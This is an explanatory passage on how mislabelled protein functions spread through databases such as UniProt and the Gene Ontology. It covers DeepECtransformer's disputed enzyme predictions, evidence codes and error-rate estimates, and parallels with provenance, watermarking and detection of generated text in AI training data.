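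The network was trained on a random 80% of the enzymes, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. It had an F1 score of 0.96 on enzymes that all three compared tools could handle. But most of the test enzymes had been labeled by the same automated systems as the training enzymes, and a random split puts close relatives in both sets. The score therefore mainly measures how well the network reproduces UniProt's labels.

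UniProt listed one algal enzyme as an L-lactate dehydrogenase, but the network predicted that it was a malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test by Kim and colleagues confirmed the prediction.

Tests on less familiar enzymes gave much lower scores. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues, 2025) lists results for 149 enzymes often used as a hard benchmark. DeepECtransformer scored 0.35, slightly below the 0.39 of an ordinary similarity search. These scores are averaged differently from the 0.96, so the size of the drop is uncertain. HiFi-NN, the paper's own method, scored 0.62 after training on a reduced set of Swiss-Prot enzymes.

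They then raised HiFi-NN's score with untested labels. They took three million sequences labelled by similarity search, kept the 2.1 million for which HiFi-NN predicted the same label, and added them to the set of examples it looks up. The larger set helped on the 149 enzymes but made little difference on 244 enzymes newly added to Swiss-Prot. The researchers suggest that this is because the added sequences happened to resemble the 149.

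Other researchers have already built on DeepECtransformer's output. *A Data-Driven Approach to Enhance the Prediction of Bacteria–Metabolite Interactions* (2025) found that the network got all four parts of the EC number right 67% of the time. The study then used the network's predictions for bacterial proteins as input to another model, which predicts what gut bacteria consume and produce.

### Checking 453 predictions

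Kim and colleagues had also applied the network to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions lacked good experimental evidence. It assigned full or partial EC numbers to 464 of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 of these predictions one by one against databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
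| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's existing label | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Wrong, with the same EC number given to several proteins | 126 | 28% |

UniProt listed the same EC number for 121 of the 136 known functions. Of those numbers, 87% were in the release that supplied the training data, so the network could have memorised them. However, Kim and colleagues had not presented every prediction as new. They reported 295 complete EC numbers that only their network had supplied.

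Thomas's account of the dispute, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), gives slightly different counts, 135 known and 148 repeated. It was written when the critique was still a preprint.

Detecting many of the contradictions requires knowledge that isn't in the protein's own sequence. The network labelled one protein, YjhQ, as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It predicted that another, YrhB, catalyzes a reaction that a different *E. coli* enzyme, QueD, carries out. Mutants without QueD lack the activity altogether, so YrhB can't be supplying it.

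The repeated labels suggest that the network defaulted to common ones. It labeled 12 of the proteins as histidine kinases. *E. coli* has 29 known histidine kinases, so repetition alone isn't evidence of error, but none of the 12 resembles that family, and experiments have shown that eight of them have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that when a model can't use a sequence to distinguish between possible functions, its predictions follow the label frequencies in its training data. A common database label can then spread to proteins that don't resemble the ones it came from.

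These are difficult proteins, left over after decades of work on one of the best-studied bacteria, so the 54% error rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary enzymes. Most of these proteins may also have functions outside the 2,802 EC numbers the network was trained on. The network can only assign those numbers or give no answer, whereas AlphaFold 2 can output coordinates for a shape nobody has seen before.

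### Laboratory tests that seemed to confirm the model

Kim and colleagues had tested three of the new predictions, chosen at random from those for proteins likely to dissolve well, and all three proteins catalysed the predicted reaction in a test tube. This is weak evidence about hundreds of predictions, because even if half were wrong, three random picks would all be right one time in eight.

The critics accepted only one of the three, YgfF as a glucose dehydrogenase, although an existing classification of its protein family already predicted this. They judged YjdM uncertain because in most bacteria its gene isn't near the genes that usually accompany its supposed function.

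They rejected the third, YciO. The network had predicted that it performs the same reaction as TsaC, a related enzyme that helps make a modified building block of transfer RNA. Kim and colleagues measured YciO's activity as more than six times as high as the published range for the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues instead compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found it about 20,000 times slower. Thomas explains that earlier work from de Crécy-Lagard's laboratory had also shown that *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO.

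YciO probably evolved from a copy of TsaC and kept most of its active site, which would explain its faint activity. Because the two proteins share this site, it can't be used to tell them apart. This weakens Kim and colleagues' view that the network's focus on a sequence pattern typical of TsaC's family was a good sign. To distinguish the proteins, the critics point to a positively charged patch on YciO's surface that TsaC lacks, which suggests a role involving ribosomal RNA.

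The closest match to YciO in the training data already had TsaC's EC number. If that match was really another YciO, the network had learned a misannotation and reproduced it, but Kim and colleagues don't say whether it was. The network also gave its rejected prediction for YciO a score of 0.91, higher than the 0.63 for YgfF. Three proteins are too few to judge calibration, but a filter that kept only high-scoring predictions would have kept the wrong label for YciO and might have dropped the right one for YgfF.

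The critics based their verdicts on existing evidence and judgement and did not run new experiments on all 453 proteins. De Crécy-Lagard also had a long-standing research interest in YciO. The critique appeared 20 months after the original paper. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, says that de Crécy-Lagard contacted the authors and the journal and that her team's rebuttal was rejected several times.

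Kim and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. In January 2026, KAIST, the Korean institute where most of them work, announced a review by three of them on using AI to discover gene functions. The review recommends active learning, in which researchers test the predictions a model is least certain about and add the results to its training data. It also recommends sharing failed experiments and developing models that can justify their answers biologically. Active learning would add the experimental evidence that DeepECtransformer's training mostly lacked. But if it used the network's current scores to choose what to test, it would probably have skipped YciO.

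### Names for uncharacterised proteins

By 2024, Google's language model ProtNLM had named the proteins in more than 28 million of UniProtKB's 246 million records, or roughly one in nine.

*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025) describes how ProtNLM was trained. One part was trained on Pfam to predict a protein family's identifier and description. The other was trained on the names of millions of UniProt proteins, after the developers had cleaned up the wording. ProtNLM writes free text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of functions as DeepECtransformer is. But most of the names it learned from were inferred, and cleaning up the wording doesn't show whether a name is right.

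*Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* tested ProtNLM's first release indirectly. The researchers reasoned that if the model's names for unfamiliar proteins were made up, proteins in the same group would receive many different names. They compared groups of well-understood proteins with groups of almost unknown ones. The range of names differed significantly between the two sets, but most groups in both had very uniform names. This uniformity is only mildly reassuring, because a model can repeat the same error, as DeepECtransformer did when it wrongly labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases.

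The same paper shows how much work it can take to determine what a new protein family does. The researchers combined information from neighbouring genes, searches for distant relatives and structure-based predictions to form a testable hypothesis that one family is a toxin that blocks protein production.

Bateman and colleagues call ProtNLM accurate, but their description of it gives no error rate for the 28 million names, no minimum score for publishing one, and no procedure for withdrawing one. Errors from UniProt's older rules are easier to correct. With each release, UniProt's software checks every unreviewed record against every rule and updates the annotations, so fixing a rule should also fix the annotations that depend on it. ProtNLM's names don't come from such rules, so to correct them across a whole protein family, UniProt would probably have to override the names or use a new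 version of the model.

UniProt tests some models before using them. It invited outside teams to predict which parts of proteins bind metals and gave them a test set of one million proteins. All the entries produced many false positives. UniProt's curators also helped prepare the test set for a separate competition on predicting protein functions. That competition went better, and UniProt may use some of the winning code.

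ProtNLM's names could become training data for its successors, because half of the system was trained on the same field it now fills in. A developer can exclude the predicted names, but only by checking UniProt's evidence codes. Before ProtNLM, anyone training a model could have seen from the word "uncharacterized" that a protein had no known function.

Enzyme models that train on EC numbers, as DeepECtransformer did, don't use the protein names that ProtNLM predicts. But Bateman and colleagues say that UniProt and Google are exploring how to extend ProtNLM to other annotation fields. If these include EC numbers, later enzyme models could train directly on ProtNLM's predictions.

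## Provenance records in biology and in AI data

Provenance is the record of where a data item came from. UniProt's evidence codes are one form of it, and they let a developer leave ProtNLM's names out of a training set. A provenance record can include the kind of evidence behind a label, such as an experiment or a similarity search, and the exact record that supplied the label. It can also be used to pass corrections from that source record to every copy. Biological databases are fairly good at recording the kind of evidence, inconsistent at naming the source, and poor at passing on corrections, except where software recalculates labels from a central rule.

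### Evidence codes

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for describing what a protein does, which larger process it takes part in and where in the cell it works. Its terms form a hierarchy from broad to specific. Whoever attaches a term to a protein, whether a curator or a program, also attaches a code for the evidence. Some common codes are:

- **IDA** (direct assay): a laboratory tested the protein itself.
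- **IMP** (mutant phenotype): researchers altered the gene and observed the effect.
- **ISS** (sequence or structural similarity): a curator accepted a term because the protein resembles one that already has it.
- **IBA** (biological aspect of ancestor): a curator used a family tree of proteins to infer that some of them inherited a function from a common ancestor.
- **IEA** (electronic annotation): software assigned the term, and nobody reviewed it individually.

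In the June 2019 release of UniProt-GOA, the collection of GO annotations for UniProt's proteins, 99% of annotations had IEA labels (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Detecting Gene Ontology misannotations using taxon-specific rate ratio comparisons*). A user who keeps only annotations with experimental labels therefore discards nearly the whole collection.

The codes also indicate less about accuracy than they seem to. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns against using them as a measure of quality, because researchers can apply the same technique well or badly.

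### Estimating errors by adding more

In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) tested how much the kind of evidence matters. They had no list of the wrong labels in the GO database, so they added errors and measured the effect.

They split the curated labels in the March 2006 release into 135,477 with the ISS code and 182,828 with other codes. The second group included experiments, statements in papers and curators' own inferences. The method had four steps:

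1. Take each of the 59,251 proteins with non-ISS labels and search for similar proteins. Treat the GO terms of each match as predictions, and calculate the match's precision, the share of its terms that the first protein also has. Keep the match with the highest precision.
2. Replace a random 2% of the matched proteins' terms with an error marker, then 4%, and so on up to 40%. Average precision fell in an almost perfectly straight line.
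3. Estimate the precision the matches would have if none of the original labels were wrong.
4. Extend the line backwards until it reaches this ceiling. The distance gives the error rate of the original labels.

For the non-ISS labels, the observed precision was 0.758, one estimate of the ceiling was 0.882, and the slope of the line was −0.706. The error rate is therefore

(0.882 − 0.758)/0.706 ≈ 18%

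Using another estimate of the ceiling, the error rate was 13%. For ISS labels, it was 49% with either ceiling. Jones and colleagues estimated the error rate for all curated labels at 28% to 30%.

These figures depend heavily on the ceiling. The higher estimate for non-ISS labels assumes that, without errors, any two proteins with at least one term in common would agree completely. Jones and colleagues call this assumption very optimistic, and it raises the estimated error rate. The lower estimate uses matches between pairs of UniProt-annotated proteins and assumes their labels have no errors, which lowers the estimated rate.

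The matching rule creates another difficulty because it counts a prediction as correct only if the two terms are identical. A broad but true term is therefore marked wrong if the curator chose a more specific one, and so is a correct prediction of a function that nobody has yet recorded for the protein. Under the optimistic ceiling, all such disagreements between partly matching proteins count as errors. Jones and colleagues required identical terms because, in their earlier work, accepting nearby terms raised precision so much that the measure lost much of its meaning.

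Extending the line backward probably also exaggerates the error rate. Suppose half the labels in a database are wrong and precision would be 1 without errors, so the observed precision is 0.5. Replacing 10% of the labels with wrong ones lowers precision by only 0.05, because half of the replaced labels were already wrong. The slope is therefore −0.5, and the method estimates an error rate of (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or 100%, when the true rate is 50%.

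If existing errors reduce precision in the same proportion as added ones, the error rate is instead 1 minus the observed precision divided by the ceiling. Applied to the published measurements, this formula gives lower rates:

| Labels | Observed precision | Ceiling | Published error rate | Proportional formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without similarity (non-ISS) | 0.758 | 0.851 to 0.882 | 13% to 18% | 11% to 14% |
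| With similarity (ISS) | 0.305 | 0.442 to 0.443 | 49% | 31% |

The overall rate would be about 20%. Labels made by similarity still have more than twice the error rate of the others, so the main comparison is more reliable than the 49% figure. Even the lower figures are uncertain, because the published estimate changed when Jones and colleagues used a different similarity cutoff for the search, and a database's real error rate doesn't depend on how someone searches it.

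The comparison also can't show why the ISS labels were worse. A curator may have copied a correct label to the wrong protein, or copied a label that was already wrong. Jones and colleagues wanted to separate these cases but couldn't identify the original labels that curators had copied, because the evidence code gave only the method of inference and the database linked each ISS label to an outside record that could correspond to several sequences.

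### Evidence codes as a filter

Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012) found much less difference between reviewed and unreviewed labels in a later study, *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*. They took labels from January 2008 and checked what had happened to them by January 2011. They counted a label as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if a new experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it. They defined reliability as the share of confirmed labels among those confirmed or rejected.

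Electronic labels had an average reliability of 0.52. Labels that curators had assigned without direct experimental evidence scored only 0.33, mainly because the database had withdrawn many mouse labels with the code RCA (reviewed computational analysis) over doubts about the papers behind them. Without the RCA labels, the curated labels scored 0.58, slightly above the electronic ones.

These scores don't measure accuracy, because most labels had been neither confirmed nor rejected, and a database may remove a correct label for technical reasons. But the mouse labels show that one bad batch can change the apparent reliability of a whole evidence code. A filter tuned on one release could therefore work badly on the next.

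The kind of label most prone to error can also change. Wei and colleagues looked for GO terms that were common in one group of organisms and rare in another, then checked the rare cases by hand. The term "nucleus", for example, was assigned to about 35% of the fungal proteins they studied but only 6 of 19,922 proteins from bacteria, which have no nucleus. The researchers found 250 probable errors across 20 well-studied species in the November 2018 release. Of these, 56% had the IBA code and 37% were electronic labels, although IBA labels made up at most 11% of all labels for these species.

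The IBA label didn't appear in the release that Wei and colleagues compare with Jones and colleagues' study, so a user who had learned to distrust ISS labels would have missed most of these errors. However, IBA labels may not be worse overall, because the search could only find functions that looked out of place in a group of organisms, and inference from family trees is prone to that mistake.

Users handle evidence codes differently. Škunca and colleagues write that many users give electronic labels less weight or leave them out. Jones and colleagues report that software that predicts GO terms commonly relied on ISS labels, and they advised its designers to avoid them. One web tool shows every label regardless of its code, with reviewed ones in blue and automatic ones in grey, and leaves the user to decide (LBGI's *What is the source the Gene Ontology annotation?*).

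Developers of machine-learning models need many examples, which gives them a strong reason not to filter labels by evidence. DeepECtransformer was trained mostly on labels that UniProtKB had marked as unreviewed. A researcher who looks up one protein can read its evidence code and discount the label accordingly, but the codes are missing from the training data when a model is trained on labels alone.

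### Naming the source record

To find out why a label is wrong, a curator needs to know which record it came from. Since 2006, submitters have been able to name that record in a GenBank field called the inference qualifier.

Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured provenance in 73% of them. Ten percent of the records with provenance, about nine million, cited a sequence record that the database had since removed or merged with another. Nobody can easily check the labels on these records against their source any more, and the reason for the removal may also apply to the copied labels. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, though, because databases also remove duplicates and poor-quality sequences.

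Goudey and colleagues think 10% is an underestimate. Many notes gave a record's identifier without a version number, so it was unclear which version the submitter had used. The count also covers only sources that disappeared. If a source stayed in the database and its owner corrected the label, the link would still work even though the copy remained wrong.

A record of only the last step may also not be enough to trace a label that has been copied several times. Suppose each record in a chain independently has a 73% chance of having structured provenance, which is always enough to find the previous record. Someone could then trace a label back through two copies 53% of the time, but through five copies only 21% of the time. If 10% of the provenance entries lead to dead links, the five-copy figure drops to 12%. Real chains may be easier or harder to trace because gaps in their records may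 not be independent, since laboratories that use the same software tend to leave out the same information.

Gene Ontology (GO) has similar gaps in its provenance records. It states that electronic labels generally can't be traced to an experiment. According to *Local Function Conservation in Sequence and Structure Space*, UniProt-GOA only began tracking the exact origin of these labels in May 2007.

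IBA labels are an exception. According to Gene Ontology, each one can be traced to the experimental annotations that support it. Wei and colleagues used these links to explain why a DNA-repair protein from the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* was wrongly labeled "nucleus" and "mitochondrion", which bacteria don't have. The links led to six related proteins from a rat, a mouse, a worm, two yeasts and a plant.

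The plant protein's place in the family tree explained the mistake. It sat on a branch with the bacterial proteins, probably because plants inherited that gene from the bacterial ancestor of their mitochondria, so the most recent common ancestor of all six proteins was the root of the tree. When the curators assigned the two terms to that ancestor, every bacterial member of the family inherited them. Wei and colleagues think the tree was probably right and that the curators had inferred too much from it.

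So the evidence code with the best links to its sources also accounted for most of the errors in that search. Traceable labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but when one is wrong, a curator can find the faulty step and look for everything that depends on that step.

### Getting corrections to the copies

Even trivial errors can be hard to remove. Dozens of records still contained the misspelling "Putaitve" seven years after researchers had described it in a paper, although a text search finds every copy and anyone can see the word is wrong without knowing biology. A wrong enzyme name is much harder to fix, because the same words are correct in other records.

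The case is weaker evidence of copying from record to record. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports that six of the eight protein families in which the misspelling clustered came from a single genome project. That project's software could have applied one misspelled description to many proteins at once. Either way, correcting one record did not correct the others.

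In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) found a way to look for missed corrections without a record of who copied what. UniProt keeps nearly all its old releases, so they followed sentences through the comments in these releases and noted when each sentence entered and left each protein's entry.

Reuse was extreme in TrEMBL, the automatic part of UniProtKB. Its May 2012 release contained 26.7 million sentences, only 8,131 of them distinct. Across all releases of UniProtKB, Bell and colleagues identified 8,355 sentences that had disappeared from their original entries but survived in others. Of these, 3,835 were still in the database in 2012.

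One such sentence suggested that a protein might help make lipopolysaccharides, fatty molecules in the outer membranes of many bacteria. Curators removed it from the original entry and replaced it with a caution that researchers had initially believed this. The sentence stayed in another protein's entry for ten more releases, about three years.

A surviving sentence isn't always wrong. In another case, UniProt moved information about an unusual amino acid from the comments to a different part of the record, and nine entries kept the old sentence. The information in them was still correct. Bell and colleagues therefore checked 122 of the sentences by hand:

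| Verdict | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | 36 | 29.5% |
| Inconsistent, but with the same biological meaning | 29 | 23.8% |
| Accurate | 28 | 23.0% |
| In too many entries to check | 15 | 12.3% |
| Possibly erroneous | 14 | 11.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 35% for inconsistent sentences, which doesn't match these counts.)

The sample included sentences the team had used to develop its procedure and some very short ones. A more systematic sample of 65 longer sentences had a slightly lower error rate, 25%. Only 32 of the 65 were still in the database, and the team judged four of these wrong and ten possibly wrong. Four in 32 would mean roughly 480 errors among all the surviving sentences, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. The verdicts also involve judgement. Bell and colleagues sent three cases to UniProt's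 staff, who agreed on two and thought current knowledge couldn't settle the third.

The method misses any label that someone reworded while copying it. It can also miss copies in other databases. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* describes a sentence that appeared in PRINTS, a collection of protein patterns, in about 1999 and in the larger InterPro database a year later. In 2008, the sentence appeared in a second InterPro record at around the same time as it disappeared from PRINTS, but someone looking only at InterPro would see nothing unusual.

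Wei and colleagues also found that corrections were slow. Of the 250 probable errors in the November 2018 release, UniProt-GOA had corrected 63, or 25%, by the following June. Schnoes and colleagues had rechecked a sample of wrong enzyme labels and found nearly all of them unchanged. Across all species, the number of "nucleus" and "mitochondrion" labels on proteins from organisms without these structures rose from 453 to 466 between the two UniProt-GOA releases. UniProt-GOA removed these labels from the *E. coli* version of the DNA-repair protein, but they remained in EcoCyc, a separate *E. coli* database that had imported them.

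Software can correct many records quickly if it applies the corrections from one place. In 2010, the Gene Ontology (GO) began restricting some terms to certain groups of organisms. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* reports that the first automated check found about 1.6 million wrong labels, which were then corrected. As with UniProt's annotation rules, curators can change one rule instead of finding each copy of an error.

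This works only when a rule can describe the error and someone enforces the rule. Of the 43 terms that Wei and colleagues found on the wrong proteins in the June 2019 release, 12 broke GO's existing restrictions. Recalculating labels by rule also doesn't correct the copies that other databases have stored.

### Documentation of AI training data

Developers can document an AI training set by listing the collections in it, the filters they applied and the models that generated any synthetic text. When they publish this information, others can trace how one dataset led to another. For example, anyone can trace the selection of IMU-1's training data partly to a Llama model's ratings.

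Such documentation describes whole collections, so it can show that a biased filter shaped a dataset but not where an individual sentence came from. A dataset can also keep each page's web address and collection date. These record where the developer found the text, but the page's owner may have copied it from elsewhere or generated it with a model. The page can also change, or disappear and leave the kind of dead link that Goudey and colleagues counted in GenBank.

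Corrections are also harder to apply in AI. If a developer removes bad pages from a dataset, people who downloaded the old version still have them, much as EcoCyc kept labels that UniProt-GOA had removed. Models already trained on those pages also stay the same, as does any text they have written. UniProt can run a corrected rule over its whole database every few weeks, whereas the most direct equivalent for a language model is to retrain it.

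### Watermarks and content labels

Watermarks are meant to keep generated text identifiable wherever it is copied. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A 200-token passage written by a person would contain about 100 of them, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 15. If a model's passage of the same length contained 130, the probability of a count that high by chance would be below 1 in 50,000.

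A watermark, like an evidence code, records the kind of origin. If each developer has its own key, the watermark can also show whose model wrote the text, but not which documents the model drew on. Text without a watermark may still come from a model, because many models don't add watermarks, and someone can remove one by having a different model rewrite the text.

Content labels put similar information in a file's metadata, sometimes with a history of edits, so they can hold more information about the source than a watermark can. They are also easier to lose, because copying a paragraph from a labelled file into a web page does not copy the label. Neither method lets a developer recall a false statement after it has been copied into other datasets.

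### Detectors of generated text

Without a watermark or label, a developer has to guess the origin of a text from the text itself. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes several detectors that look for unusually predictable writing. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how the probability a language model assigns to it changes. Binoculars measures how predictable a passage is under two closely related models and compares the results, which helps correct for prompts that make almost any answer predictable.

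Myakala and colleagues' tool evaluates a whole collection instead of single passages, so that errors on individual documents can average out. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how closely three small language models' predictability scores match for each document. Generated text tends to have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and more closely matched scores. The tool then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of human text written before generative models were common.

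With a simple threshold for calling a collection contaminated, the tool flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, so a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would really be 20%. Estimating the threshold on a separate clean sample and using a more stable calculation of normal variation brought the rate close to its target. The tool also needs separate settings for legal, clinical and programming text, because people write these in a repetitive way that resembles model output.

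These are small experiments on English text, with one round of generation. Myakala and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned a model on contaminated data at this scale, so they couldn't test whether removing the generated text would help. Removing more text than had been generated risked harm.

When people wrote most of the text, a detector's false alarms can remove a lot of human writing. Suppose that models wrote 100 of 1,000 web pages, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the human pages. It then flags 80 generated pages and 90 human ones. Deleting all of them reduces the generated share from 10% to 2.4%, but people wrote more than half of the deleted pages. If the false alarms are concentrated in legal or clinical writing, the dataset loses much more of that writing than the 10% average suggests.

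### How much of the web is generated

The share of human text in new data strongly affects how fast the errors in mixed training data fade, yet nobody can measure that share directly. Myakala and colleagues conclude that developers have to treat any large web crawl as contaminated "to an unknown degree". An estimate from a detector depends on the detector's errors. If it flags a share F of all pages, catches a share d of the generated ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the generated share is

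(F − f)/(d − f)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of pages and catches 80% of the generated ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of human pages, models wrote 33% of all pages, but if it wrongly flags 20%, they wrote only 17%. A fourfold error in the false-alarm rate, like the one in Myakala and colleagues' first threshold, can therefore halve the estimate.

Detectors also become harder to check over time. Researchers can measure false alarms on pages published before generative models existed, but human writing changes, so the measured rate may not hold for current pages. How often a detector misses generated text depends on which model wrote it, and for most web pages the model is unknown. Two surveys could also reasonably disagree about how to classify a page that a person wrote and had a model correct for grammar, or one that a model wrote from a person's three notes.

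### Marking and disclosure rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The act set August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

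Companies that offer general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they don't have to list every document. This duty began to apply to new models in August 2025.

Marking shows what kind of source content came from, and it could make future web data easier to sort if the marks survive copying and developers check for them. Evidence from UniProt suggests that checking matters as much as survival, since enzyme models have trained on labels that were clearly tagged as unreviewed. Training summaries can name major sources, which may help outsiders notice that two models depend on the same collection. Neither duty creates a way to notify everyone who has trained on a document that its author has corrected it.

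## Trusted seed sets in biology and in AI data

Corrections spread most reliably when many labels depend on one small collection that somebody maintains. Biological databases have several of these trusted collections, called seed sets, and use them to label everything else. The nearest equivalents in AI are text from before chatbots became common, newly collected human writing, and examples that developers pay experts to write.

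### How curators review a protein

The best-known seed set in biology is Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB. Its curators choose papers that report something important about a protein, then add the findings to the protein's record as a short summary for readers and in standard vocabularies for software.

Bateman and colleagues give the example of BLVRB, a human enzyme known for helping the fetal liver break down haem. A later paper showed that it also modifies other proteins, including the insulin receptor, and so inhibits insulin signalling. The curators added this function to BLVRB's record, created entries for the chemical reactions involved, and marked the modified positions in the records of three target proteins.

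A protein's reviewed label may be based on its similarity to a protein of known function rather than on an experiment on the protein itself. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) reports that this was the case for over 70% of the reviewed proteins in UniProtKB and RefSeq. More recent Swiss-Prot figures suggest the same pattern. Only 21% of entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, while for 67% the evidence is resemblance to other proteins (Expasy, *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics*, 2026). These percentages concern existence rather than function, but if nobody has detected a protein, probably nobody has tested its function either.

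Experiments directly support only a minority of Swiss-Prot's labels, so most have a copy depth of at least one, and software that copies from them adds another step. Swiss-Prot's low error rate in most of the 37 enzyme families must therefore owe a good deal to how carefully curators check transferred labels.

### A separate cutoff for each family

Extending reviewed labels to other proteins requires a rule for how similar the proteins must be. Levy and colleagues cite evidence that no single rule works. In one study, all pairs of enzymes shared a full EC number only when their sequences were more than 80% identical, but some pairs that were just 16% identical also shared one. In another, for 60% of EC classes with more than two members, no similarity threshold perfectly separated the class from the rest.

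Pfam, the database of protein domains, sets a separate cutoff for each family:

1. A curator selects representative members of the family and aligns their sequences. This is the seed alignment.
2. Software converts the alignment into a profile hidden Markov model, the kind of model that Schnoes and colleagues used to check enzyme labels.
3. The curator scores a large sequence collection and sets a cutoff that admits as many relatives as possible without admitting known outsiders.
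4. Software adds every new sequence that scores above the cutoff.

Suppose the lowest-scoring true member of family A scores 300 and the highest-scoring outsider scores 250, while the corresponding scores for family B are 90 and 60. A shared cutoff low enough to keep all of family B would let outsiders into family A. A shared cutoff of 275 would keep outsiders out of family A but reject many members of family B. With separate cutoffs, software can sort both families correctly.

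HAMAP, a system run by the Swiss-Prot group, adds an annotation rule to each family model. The rule lists the labels a matching protein should receive, such as a name and an EC number. It can also set conditions, for example that the protein has certain amino acids or comes from a bacterium. UniProt applies HAMAP's rules as part of its larger rule system.

These methods give a small number of reviewed records great influence. Bateman and colleagues report that 28.3 million UniProtKB records listed a chemical reaction in 2024, of which only 231,709 were reviewed, or one for every 121 unreviewed records. After UniProt added a new set of family models, its system for automatically generating annotation rules produced 9,141 rules and 119.6 million predictions, an average of about 13,000 per rule.

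A good cutoff can't prevent every error. Many enzymes that act on carbohydrates have a separate module that binds the carbohydrate, and the same module occurs in enzymes with different functions. Holliday and colleagues explain that software often matches only this module and then copies the label of the whole enzyme. The match is genuine, but it gives little information about the part that carries out the reaction. Requiring a match to the complete active site would prevent many such mistakes, although Holliday and colleagues note that strict requirements leave far more proteins unlabeled.

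### Tracing each label to an experiment

The Gene Ontology Consortium tries to keep chains of copied labels short by controlling what curators can copy from. Its *Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity (ISS)* tells curators who assign a term by similarity to enter a stable database identifier for the source. This makes the source easier to find, but the source's own label could still be a copy. A Consortium discussion note proposes allowing ISS labels only when the source sequence has been studied experimentally, which would give every ISS label a copy depth of one.

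Tree-based annotation requires experimental evidence. Curators start with a family tree of related genes from many organisms and review every experimental finding about them. They choose the most informative functions, then mark the branch where each one probably arose and any branch where it was later lost. The living descendants inherit the functions that were not lost. Gene Ontology has supported this work since 2008 and says it is now the largest source of manually reviewed annotations in its collection. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how the method produced a set of human gene functions.

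For example, the human gene *ATG7* is labeled as activating a small protein called Atg8, based on experiments in mice and baker's yeast. Its family has ten human members that activate different proteins, so a method that labels whole families can't assign any one function to all ten. Curators can record in the tree that the ancestor of *UBA7* activated ubiquitin and that *UBA7* later switched to a different target, ISG15. Software that copied the label of the most similar gene could easily miss the switch.

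Feuermann and colleagues built models for 6,333 gene families and assigned 68,667 functions, covering about 82% of human protein-coding genes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments on human genes alone would have covered 68%. A second version of the assignments covers 84%, but only 47% of human genes have labels for all three aspects of function that the Gene Ontology describes.

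The inference can still go wrong, as it did when curators placed the label "nucleus" too far back in a family tree, so bacterial proteins inherited it. The method limits how many times a label is copied, but a single copy can span a billion years of evolution.

Software can place proteins from newly sequenced genomes on the reviewed trees and assign functions accordingly. Aleksander and colleagues explain that these labels receive the general code for electronic annotation. A user who discards everything with that code therefore loses these labels along with much less careful ones.

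GO is stricter than UniProt about predictions from AI models. Aleksander and colleagues say that predictions from the latest function-prediction competition were not precise enough, so GO leaves them out. UniProt has published the names ProtNLM predicted for millions of proteins.

### How little the seeds cover

Swiss-Prot held about 0.3% of UniProtKB's entries in 2021, and its share has barely changed. UniProt (2026) lists 574,627 reviewed entries out of 203 million in January 2026, or 0.28%. By November, Swiss-Prot had grown by 1,446 entries. At that rate, adding the 141 million entries UniProt planned to keep would take about 75,000 years. Curators also spend time updating existing entries, so the growth rate doesn't measure all their work. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026) reports that there are few professional biocurators worldwide and that their work is chronically underfunded.

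The reviewed entries are also concentrated in a few organisms. Expasy counts 14,947 species in Swiss-Prot, of which 6,083 have a single entry. The top twenty account for 21% of all entries, led by humans, mice and thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. The actual concentration is higher, because the count treats strains as separate species. *E. coli* appears 22 times among the 250 most common names, and those 22 have about 23,000 entries combined, more than humans have.

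Tree-based annotation covers more genes but has a similar bias. In the genomes that Aleksander and colleagues examined, it covered an average of 78% of protein-coding genes in vertebrates, 49% in bacteria, 43% in plants and 35% in archaea.

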